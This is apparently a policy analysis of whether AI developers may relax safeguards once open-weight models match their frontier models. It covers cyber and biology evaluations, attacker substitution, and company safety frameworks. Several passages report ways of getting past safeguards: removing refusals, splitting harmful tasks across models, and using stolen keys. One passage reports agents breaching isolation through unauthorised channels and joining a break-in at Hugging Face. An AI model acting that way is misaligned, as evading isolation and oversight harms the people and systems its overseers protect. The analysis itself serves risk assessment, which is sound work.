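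According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the estimate that GLM-5.3 trails by six to seven months on cyber dates from 16 October. It matters a lot which date the lag is counted back from. Counting back from late August, when Z.ai released the weights, gives a date around February, when Opus 4.6 was new, while counting back from the estimate gives a date around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A developer therefore has to compare GLM-5.3 directly with a particular model to know whether it has matched it.

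Z.ai's own results make the gap look smaller. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding known vulnerabilities, and beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working attack. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, so it may really have caught up at that while remaining behind at other parts of an attack.

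| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
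| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

### When general and cyber ability diverge

The CAISI figures show GLM-5.2 closer to the best closed models in cyber than in general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was closer in general ability than in cyber. In a joint test in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly below the best recent models. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most severe outcome, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

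The institutes did not convert this gap into months. Raschka's index puts Kimi K3 95 days behind at release, about level with closed models from late April. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, scored about 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's testing, nine points above Kimi K3. Small differences on this test mean little, but nine points is well above the three-point difference between GLM-5.2's scores in the two assessments (21% and 24%). A developer that relied on the general index would probably have thought Kimi K3 was closer to closed models in cyber capability than it was.

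The same mistake is possible with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which leads Raschka's comparison. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities, so its 93-day lag in general ability can't be used to estimate its lag in cyber.

A model can also become dangerous well before it reaches parity. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 completed one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models that UK AISI / CAISI had tested succeeded in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given initial access. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate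 precisely, and in a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

Price also affects how many attempts an attacker can afford. AISI put the cost of one full-length simulated attack at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Many cheap attempts can partly make up for lower ability, at least where failures go unnoticed. A developer should therefore judge parity separately for each harm, considering both whether the open-weight model is good enough to cause it and how the two models rank.

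### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology than on cyber abilities. AISI warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other abilities, and nobody seems to have published an equally careful estimate for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks.

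Saying that open-weight models are "a few months" behind the frontier is too vague to support a decision about safeguards against biological weapons. Most biology tests measure whether a model can answer questions, which is only part of what a novice would need to produce a weapon. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right.

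### Which of a developer's models have rivals matched?

Open-weight models lag by several months, so they usually match a model that its developer is already replacing. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Opus 4.7 on 16 April, so by the time GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in June, Anthropic was selling a newer model and had given selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. Subtracting what attackers could do without the newest model lowers its risk rating only a little. In the invented example, the absolute risk is 3 and the marginal risk before parity is 2.7, a tenth lower.

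Open-weight models justify even less leniency in rating unreleased models. Epoch AI and Raschka both count only publicly available closed models, and both note that companies may have had better ones earlier. If a company's internal model is three months ahead of its public one, and open-weight models trail the public one by five months, the internal model is about eight months ahead of anything an attacker can download. Open-weight models therefore give the developer little reason to protect the internal model less carefully against theft.

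The discount may apply soon after release. If the lag is four to seven months, a developer that rates a new model in January should expect an open-weight model to match it by the summer. AISI cautioned that the lag up to GLM-5.2 does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. But if Lambert is right that GLM-5.3 crossed the same threshold as Mythos Preview less than five months later, the jump gave defenders no more time than usual.

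### Mistakes about a rival's ability

Scores on public tests can make a rival model look better than it is, because developers can train towards well-known tests and the answers sometimes end up in the training data. Epoch AI notes evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers optimise harder for public tests.

GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a private test that CAISI wrote, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, although Z.ai had placed its coding ability roughly between the later Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on this test against 61% for Opus 4.8. The gap was smaller on a well-known public coding test, at 75% against 87%. A developer that accepted Z.ai's description would have thought GLM-5.2 had matched a later model than it had.

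Testers can also underestimate a rival by not trying hard enough to bring out its abilities. AISI did no special tuning and says its results probably understate open-weight models slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5% to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Refusals also lower scores, because they count as zero even when the model could have answered correctly. An attacker with the weights can remove the refusals and spend months improving the model for one purpose.

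Overestimating an open-weight model's capabilities could lead a developer to relax safeguards that still prevent harm. Underestimating them would lead it to keep safeguards that do less good than it thinks, and could also hide an increase in total risk. A developer that wants to relax its safeguards has a commercial interest in overestimating, which is a good reason to have someone else do the testing. This is fairly easy with open-weight models because an outside tester can download the same files as an attacker. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked its set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's published results.

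### The gpt-oss study

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI considered two questions, which it describes in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It asked whether attackers could modify the model until it reached the High level for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks, which is a question about absolute risk. It also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models, which is a question about marginal risk.

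*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss. The researchers simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They made versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused dangerous requests, then trained these to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High in both areas. For biology, they also compared them with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

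In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the others. It answered many written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On outside tests run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, though often by a small margin. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

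The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. All versions of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the modified model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional-level hacking challenges. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that many attempts when searching code offline, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to avoid detection on a live system.

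OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area even after this training, and the results contributed to the company's decision to release it. Both measurements mattered, because if the modified model had reached High, it would not have been safe just because other open-weight models were nearly as good, and a model below High could still have deserved caution if it had been far ahead of everything else people could download.

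The marginal comparison was less complete than the absolute one. For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3, not with any open-weight rival. For biology, they did not give the rival models the same extra training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This made gpt-oss appear to add more risk than it did, which is the safer error for a company deciding whether to release a model. A closed developer using the same method to show that a rival had caught up would need to train the rival's model as thoroughly as its own, or it might miss that the rival had already done so.

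Another result in the study bears on Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking ability. OpenAI had roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's training, but the model's biology scores were about the same as those of o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. A developer should therefore test a rival's claim to have weakened its model before relying on it, although one case in biology doesn't show that Moonshot's different measures failed.

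### A moving target

A marginal comparison goes out of date as soon as someone releases a better model. Wallace and colleagues had this problem during their study. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking appeared after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so the outside comparison left out two of the three open-weight rivals. gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for the next model once OpenAI released it.

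Repeating the test keeps the comparison current but does not prevent risk creep, so Wallace and colleagues recommend also considering absolute risk. Their comparison of gpt-oss with the High threshold stays valid longer, although better ways of modifying the model could still change the result.

A comparison from several months ago may understate what a rival open-weight model can do today. The closed developer's own model may also have changed, if the company has updated it or given it new tools. A claim of parity therefore needs a date and the exact versions of both models, and the developer has to repeat the test when either model changes.

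### Judging whether the rival's safeguards are weaker

OpenAI's clause applies only if the other developer lacks comparable safeguards, so OpenAI has to assess those too. The Next Web reports that in SaferAI's test, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. This is good evidence that the models' safeguards differ, but it leaves the comparison of their abilities incomplete, because refusals don't show what Claude could have done.

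CAISI got a different result from SaferAI for the same open-weight model, GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around refusals. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step, without saying that the purpose was malicious, it never refused. The two assessments are compatible if SaferAI's tasks were more like these ten. A developer could therefore make the same model appear to refuse more or less often by choosing which requests to test.

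An open-weight model's refusal rate is only a starting point, because users can remove the refusals. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusals of dangerous requests to nearly zero while keeping its general ability. Almost any open-weight model therefore meets the condition about weaker safeguards, so the developer's decision depends mainly on the test of ability.

A developer must also check that its own safeguards work. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Until the companies fix a weakness like this, attackers may get much the same help from the closed model as from an open-weight one. A fair test would compare the open-weight model with its refusals removed to the closed model under the best current jailbreaks.

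## Whether a second model of equal ability adds harm

Even if an open-weight model has fully caught up, a developer can relax its safeguards harmlessly only if the attackers they were stopping would have used the open-weight model anyway. The competitor clauses in OpenAI's policy and Anthropic's 2025 policy rely on something close to this assumption. Williams and colleagues break it down into three conditions, and say there may be others:

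- attackers know that the other model can help them;
- they can switch to it with little trouble;
- they gain nothing from using both models.

They call awareness and easy switching questionable, and think attackers probably do gain something from a second model.

### An example with 100 attackers

Suppose 100 attackers each make one attempt a year. An attempt succeeds 1% of the time without AI and 5% of the time with either of two equally capable models. One is a closed model that its developer hosts with perfect safeguards, and the other is open-weight. If every attacker switches freely to the open-weight model, about 5 attempts succeed each year whatever the developer does, so its safeguards prevent no successful attacks.

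Now suppose that 40 of the attackers would use only the hosted product, because they know it. While the safeguards are in place, these 40 get no help from AI and succeed 0.4 times a year (40 × 1%). The other 60 use the open-weight model and succeed 3 times a year (60 × 5%), for a total of 3.4. Removing the safeguards raises the total to 5, an increase of 47%, although the two models are equally capable.

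| Attackers who would use only the hosted model | Successes a year with its safeguards | Successes a year without them | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | None |
| 10 | 4.6 | 5 | 9% |
| 40 | 3.4 | 5 | 47% |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 400% |

For each attacker who won't switch, the safeguards prevent 0.04 successful attacks a year. If the safeguards' drawbacks are as bad as half a successful attack a year, they are worth keeping when at least 13 of the 100 attackers won't switch. A developer therefore needs to know whether the number who won't switch is closer to 5 or to 40.

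### Knowing about the alternative

Attackers who follow AI closely know about open-weight models. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, describes an attacker whom researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks traced to Zhuhai, China. The attacker ran an automated hacking agent mainly on a DeepSeek model, set up four other Chinese models (Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax), and briefly tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The researchers thought the attacker seemed to be comparing products to find a favourite. The campaign did not fully compromise any of its targets, so it is better evidence of how attackers choose models than of how much harm the models do.

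Groups linked to the Chinese state seem to have similar preferences. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) cites the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, which found that DeepSeek's models were popular with hackers in China because they perform well and users can customise them. TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used.

Ordinary developers who build software with AI have probably heard of these models too. The American company Vercel runs a service that connects software to many companies' AI models, and open-weight models handled 54% of its traffic on 25 August, according to Xinhua's *AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in reporting the success of Chinese models. Vercel's service also covers only part of the market.

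Less expert attackers may not be running open-weight models themselves. Sellers on criminal forums advertised a hacking toolkit called Xanthorox as a private AI that ran on its own servers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. Its buyers apparently wanted a private model but were unable or unwilling to set one up. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Not all of those customers were attackers, but the sellers evidently expected Claude's name to attract them.

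A developer can also alert attackers to both models by announcing that it has relaxed its safeguards because an open-weight model is just as dangerous. OpenAI's clause requires such an announcement, so the developer should weigh the risk from that publicity before deciding to relax its safeguards.

### The cost of switching

Williams and colleagues think switching models probably takes little money or effort in most cases, but that moving from a closed model to an open one could take more of both. A large model needs powerful computers, and the user has to make it work with other tools. Attackers can rent the hardware instead of buying it, or pay a company that hosts the model. Running a large model can be cheap, as AISI found with GLM-5.2. No hosting company's safeguards blocked Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox.

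Some skilled groups have already done most of the technical work needed to switch models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers who send their requests through software that gives many models a common interface. One group linked to China used such software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. For a group with this set-up, switching to an open-weight model may take little more than changing a setting.

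Yet these groups put effort into keeping their access to closed models. Google found attackers automating the registration of premium accounts, abusing free trials, and replacing accounts as companies banned them. Much of this effort would have been unnecessary if an open-weight model had met all their needs.

Attackers who steal access to a hosted model also pay less than they would to run an open-weight model on rented computers. Software usually connects to a hosted model with a secret key, and the key's owner pays for the use. Anthropic says an attacker who steals a key gains free computing power, something to sell, and cover, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. One French-speaking activist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys. Members of the extortion group ShinyHunters switched to victims' keys as soon as they obtained them.

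Another group, Russian-speaking and apparently motivated by money, tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. This group wanted the newest model, so an open-weight model that had matched an older Claude would not have satisfied it. The case therefore doesn't show that the older Claude's safeguards were still preventing much harm.

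Price and capability do not explain every choice of model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write short social media comments and make cartoons. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so the operators had to disguise their location. They could have avoided this by using capable Chinese models. OpenAI said it could not determine why they had chosen ChatGPT. They may have preferred its English or its images, or been used to it.

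### What attackers do after a refusal

These reports show that some attackers prefer closed models, but not how many would insist on one. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. There is no matching count of attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers, where no AI company can see them. A company's threat report features attackers who chose that company's product, so it can't be used to estimate the 40 in the example.

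Closed models were also more capable than open-weight ones for most of this period, so an attacker who chose Claude or Gemini may just have wanted the best model available. Such an attacker might well switch to an open-weight model of equal ability. Still, some attackers may not have needed the most capable model, since the misuse that Anthropic reported in September involved its small Haiku models as well as the larger Sonnet and Opus ones. But Anthropic does not say how much of the misuse involved Haiku, and small models are also faster and cheaper.

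A better test is what attackers do after a model refuses to help them. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead despite the refusal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says the wider operation ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on its own computers, but not whether one of them took over the planning or people did it. Hardly anyone noticed the campaign, though, and none of the videos OpenAI found on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views.

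Anthropic reports that, in a case from the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants for a Russian propaganda operation that wanted security forces to act against them. The operator switched to a version based on anonymous sources. Anthropic does not report that the operator took the original request to another model, though it might not have known if that happened. If the operator settled for the weaker version, the refusal reduced the harm even though other models were available.

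Two cases are far too few to estimate how often attackers switch. Developers could learn more by tracking a larger sample of blocked operations and counting how many continue with another model. They would miss some that continue, so the count would tend to make safeguards look more effective than they are.

### Using both models

An attacker may also gain from having two models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested pairing a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that usually doesn't. The simulated attacker gave the difficult but innocent-looking part of a task to the capable model and the easy but openly harmful part to the weaker one.

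One experiment used 300 tasks that each called for a program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and the open-weight Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time. Alone, Opus never succeeded because it refused, and Llama succeeded only about 3% of the time because it wasn't capable enough. Splitting each task but giving every part to the same model did not produce a similar gain, so the improvement came from combining the models. Adding Opus raised one small open-weight model's success rate from 24% to 50%, but another's only from 25% to 31%. The tasks were artificial and GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact rates matter less than the size of the largest jumps.

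Williams and colleagues cite this study as evidence that relaxing safeguards could add harm even when a rival has already done so. The study supports that conclusion only partly. It shows that a closed model can contribute to harm without answering a harmful request, so the perfect safeguards in the 100-attacker example are unrealistic. But Opus kept all its safeguards throughout the experiment, so the study does not show how much more harm removing its refusals would cause.

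The study also depended on one model being much more capable than the other. Combining models this way gains nothing when they are equally capable, so the finding matters mainly for the developer's newest model. Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose as either model improved, and recommended that developers keep testing a model while it is in use, because any new release could create new risks.

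Two equally capable models can complement each other if they make different mistakes. The activist who used stolen keys had AI agents check findings from different models. In the 100-attacker example, if the two models' failures were independent, an attacker who tried both would succeed 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²) instead of 5%. If every attacker could switch freely, but 20 of them would use both models if the developer removed its safeguards, removing them would raise the yearly total from 5 to about 6. That increase is close to the upper limit for those 20 attackers, because models often fail on the same problems and an attacker could get a second chance by running one model twice.

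Attackers also combine models in less dramatic ways. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that the attackers the company stopped increasingly seemed to use several models. One operation, probably Russian, had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. The user behind the Takaichi campaign kept ChatGPT for editing reports. A developer can ban such users when it identifies them. But a filter for dangerous requests will rarely catch tasks this ordinary, so relaxing the filter would add little harm of this kind.

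### Accidents grow with the number of users

The case for substitution is much weaker when nobody intends harm. A chatbot may give bad medical advice, worsen a user's delusions or encourage a suicide attempt, and a rival's careless release does not protect the developer's own users from this. Williams and colleagues point out that such harm is likely to grow with the number of people exposed to a risky model.

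Suppose a developer has 50 million users, and its model seriously harms one user in a million each year with safeguards and ten in a million without them. Removing the safeguards raises the number of people harmed each year from 50 to 500, regardless of how many people a rival's model harms.

The developer might reply that strict safeguards drive users to the careless rival. If a million users leave and face the higher rate there, ten of them will be harmed each year instead of one. Those nine additional people are few compared with the 450 whom the safeguards protect when nobody leaves. If the rival's model is no more dangerous than the developer's would be without safeguards, losing every customer would cause no more harm than removing the safeguards.

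### Loss-of-control risks add up

Parity with open-weight models also gives little reason to relax safeguards against a model escaping human control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99% (1 − 0.99²), almost twice the risk from one model.

Now suppose the developer's safeguards reduce its own model's chance to 0.1%, while the rival's model stays at 1%. The total is then about 1.10%. Removing the safeguards raises the chance for the developer's model by 0.9 points and the total by about 0.89 points, to 1.99%. In the misuse example with free switching, the added risk from the developer's model did not raise the total.

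The risks may not be independent, since companies train and test their models in similar ways. If each model has a 1% chance of failing and there is a 0.5% chance that both fail, the chance of at least one failure is 1.5%, compared with 1.99% if the risks were independent. The second model then still adds half as much risk as the first. Williams and colleagues also think several escaped models could pose more risk than the sum of their separate risks, because they might exchange code and strategies or amplify one another's harmful behaviour.

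The summer's break-ins by several companies' models during testing show on a smaller scale that such failures can add up. According to an investigation by two American research organisations, cited by Xinhua, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and documents through unauthorised channels. About 700 of them then took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody chose between these companies' models as an attacker would, so each failure added to the others. The OpenAI agents' cooperation also makes the concern about escaped models working together more plausible.

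### Which ratings parity could lower

If an equally capable model already exists, a new model's marginal risk rating could therefore be lower for deliberate misuse, but hardly lower for accidents or loss of control. The existing model makes almost no difference to the threat Anthropic describes from misaligned models. The same is probably true of automated AI research, because a second company that automates its research is likely to speed up progress further.

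The case is strongest for cyberattacks by skilled groups. They know which models are available, many already have software that can work with different models, and some already prefer open-weight ones. The case is weaker for beginners, who are probably less likely to find an open-weight model or get it working. This matters for biological weapons, since OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons both concern a model's help to people with little expertise. If such a person would use only a famous chatbot, its safeguards could still prevent an attack after open-weight models have matched it. The difference between beginners and skilled groups may not last, because companies that host open-weight models with an ordinary chat page reduce it.

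The share of attackers who would switch probably also grows with time. When an open-weight model first appears, few people know what it can do, and fewer have built tools around it. A developer's safeguards would therefore prevent more harm on the day of that release than a few months later. Before relaxing them, it would be safer for the developer to wait for evidence that the attackers it blocks are moving to the open-weight model. Even then, only the marginal figure would fall, because in the 100-attacker example the hosted model without safeguards still adds 4 successes a year compared with a world with no AI.

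## What each way of rating does to safeguards

Suppose that in the invented example, total risk with the developer's safeguards in place is 1.6 before parity and 4.1 after it.

| Invented figures, risk per year | Before parity | After parity |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk without the developer's safeguards | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Total risk with them | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Risk that the safeguards prevent | 2.6 | 0.4 |

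Once open-weight models match the frontier model, its safeguards prevent about 85% less harm, which is a good reason to review them. Whether they are still worth having depends on how bad one unit of risk is.

Suppose the safeguards cost $10 million a year, including the inconvenience to legitimate users. If a unit of risk is $10 million in fraud losses, the safeguards prevent $26 million of losses a year before parity but only $4 million after it, so they no longer pay for themselves. If a unit is instead a one in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people, or 100 expected deaths, the safeguards still prevent 40 expected deaths a year after parity, at a cost of $250,000 each. US government agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the safeguards would easily be worth keeping.

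The 0.4 is a total for all safeguards, but parity affects some much more than others. The table shows what a developer would do with each safeguard on a matched model if it rated the model by marginal risk, against a fixed baseline, or with an adjustment for a more dangerous environment.

| Safeguard | Marginal rating | Fixed-baseline rating | Environment-adjusted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters and refusals | Relax those that mostly stop people who can switch | Keep | Keep, and look for innocent-looking parts of an attack |
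| Account checks and access for vetted defenders | Open access to more users | Keep | Admit more defenders, check other accounts more strictly |
| Protection of the weights | Relax, if newer models stay protected | Keep | Keep, and strengthen for newer models |
| Monitoring and incident response | Keep most of it | Keep | Expand |
| Controls on internal use | Keep | Keep | Keep, and guard against hijacking |
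| Release of the weights | Allow, if the rival is truly equal | Allow only if the risk is acceptable without safeguards | Allow only if the risk is acceptable without safeguards in today's conditions |

### Filters and access

Once open-weight models match a frontier model, the value of its filters depends on whom they stop. A developer using a marginal rating could relax its filters for cyberattacks, which may mostly stop skilled attackers who can switch to an open-weight model, but keep those for biological weapons, which may still stop beginners. Anthropic has pledged to maintain its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons, which rules out relaxing its filters for biological weapons.

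Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) combines a fixed baseline for ratings with a marginal test for safeguards. Its misuse thresholds are set relative to a world without generative AI, so a rival's release does not affect them. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether another company's public model has reached the same threshold with less effective safeguards. If so, Google reasons, releasing its model is "less likely to materially increase risk". Unlike OpenAI in its clause, Google does not promise to announce the change or to stay more protective than the rival.

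Both a marginal rating and an environment-adjusted one can favour giving more defenders access. Limiting a model to vetted users gives defenders a head start while attackers have nothing as good. Google took this approach with Gemini 4 Argon. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding the model from the public at first, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists a trusted-access scheme, the Fairwind Program, among the safeguards. Once attackers can download an equal model, defenders lose their head start, and those still waiting for approval are worse off than the attackers. A developer using a marginal rating would then widen access because the restriction no longer prevents much harm. One using an environment-adjusted rating would widen it because defenders need more help, but would also check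 other accounts more carefully.

### Protection of the weights

When open-weight models match a frontier model, the case for protecting its weights weakens more than the case for any other safeguard, because a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one anyone can download.

Google recommends a minimum level of security for models that reach each of its critical thresholds. It may adjust that level if, for example, a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of other publicly available models with weaker security. The clause has changed since Google first published the framework:

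- **May 2024:** Google's first version had no clause about other developers' models.
- **February 2025:** Google added an example in which the similar models were widely available and had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". It also warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar protocols.
- **September 2025:** Google removed that warning and changed the example to similar public models with weaker security.
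- **April 2026:** Google kept the September wording in version 3.1, the latest that Google DeepMind lists.

The February clause is based on the argument that if a similar model has been widely available for some time without contributing to severe harm, the capability may be less dangerous than Google had thought. The September clause is based on the argument that securing a model is pointless when attackers have an easier way to get the same capability. If criminals used GLM-5.3 in a catastrophic cyberattack, it would no longer fit the February example, but it would still fit the September one. Google could then cite GLM-5.3 as a reason for weaker security just after the attack had shown how dangerous such models are.

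The current wording also covers more cases than the argument for it supports. Theft is pointless only when a rival model's weights can be downloaded. A closed chatbot is publicly available too, but an attacker still has to steal its weights, so Google's stronger security would still prevent some harm even if the chatbot's developer guards them poorly.

When it announced the February version, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem, because one company's measures do much less good if others don't take them. This supports common standards, which Google DeepMind also called for. It is a weaker reason for one company to relax its own security, unless attackers can already get an equally capable model from another company.

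Relaxing security on an older model may not save much. Google recommends what it calls Security Level 2+ for its critical thresholds on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is the second of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Those measures may include background checks and a round-the-clock security team, which a large technology company needs anyway. If the company stores old and new models on the same systems, it can't weaken protection for the old ones without exposing the new ones.

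*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April version, welcomes the move from Level 2 to Level 2+ but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement and has limited external accountability. Google therefore decides for itself whether a rival's model is similar enough to justify weaker security.

The clause also covers models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research, for which Google recommends Level 3 or 4. For these models, security is also meant to stop the model from copying its own weights out of the company. A comparable model that anyone can download makes theft by people less harmful, but it doesn't make Google's model less likely to escape. Google could reasonably relax some defences against outside thieves, but it would need to keep those that also contain the model.

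### Monitoring and controls on internal use

Monitoring helps a developer decide whether it can relax anything else, because it shows what attackers do after the developer blocks them.

A developer could stop blocking some requests but continue to record suspicious activity and ban the accounts behind it. OpenAI uses automated detection, human review and investigations after a release to find out whether a model needs further safeguards. If it removed these checks along with a filter, it might not notice that removing the filter was a mistake.

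The case for relaxing safeguards is weakest for controls on how a developer uses its own models, such as limits on what an AI agent can access, monitoring of its reasoning, and human approval for risky actions. These controls guard against the developer's own agents, so they prevent about as much harm after open-weight models catch up as they did before.

Google's framework mostly reflects this difference. Its factors for judging safeguards against misuse include the capabilities and safeguards of other companies' models. Its factors for misalignment and automated research leave these out and include how prone the model is to misbehave. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause covers both kinds of safeguard, so Google's approach is better on this point.

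A more dangerous environment could even justify tighter internal controls, because attackers with a capable open-weight model might use it to hijack a company's agents, which often have access that outsiders lack. The risk depends on what the agents can access, so it exists even if they run on an old model that attackers have no reason to steal.

### Releasing the weights

In the example, removing all safeguards after parity raises total risk from 4.1 to 4.5. Releasing the weights raises it at least as much, and a developer can restore a filter within days but can't undo a release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that users who adapt a model can accidentally weaken its safety training.

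The permanence of a weight release matters less if the rival model really is equal, since better open-weight models will probably overtake both within months. It matters much more if the developer has overestimated the rival, because the developer may then have released the most dangerous model that anyone can download, with no way to correct the mistake. Testing for parity should therefore be stricter before releasing weights than before changing a filter.

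With a fixed baseline, a developer can't justify a release by showing that open-weight models have matched its model. It would have to show that the risk is acceptable even after an attacker has removed the safeguards, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose a tiered system in which a more open release requires stronger evidence of safety. They point out that one company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

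### What the EU Code allows

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks it calls systemic, and to keep the models secure. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or in another way. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

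The Code treats security and safety differently. Commitment 6, which covers security against theft and unauthorised access, exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one downloadable model. Read literally, this requires the open-weight model to be better, not merely equal. The wording also doesn't specify which capabilities count. It would be hard to call OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol inferior to GLM-5.3, for example, when each did better on one of two cyber tests.

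Google's clause is broader than this exemption because it also covers models that are merely similar and rivals that are public but not downloadable. Google has signed the Code, so it could weaken a model's security in line with its own framework and still break its commitment under the Code.

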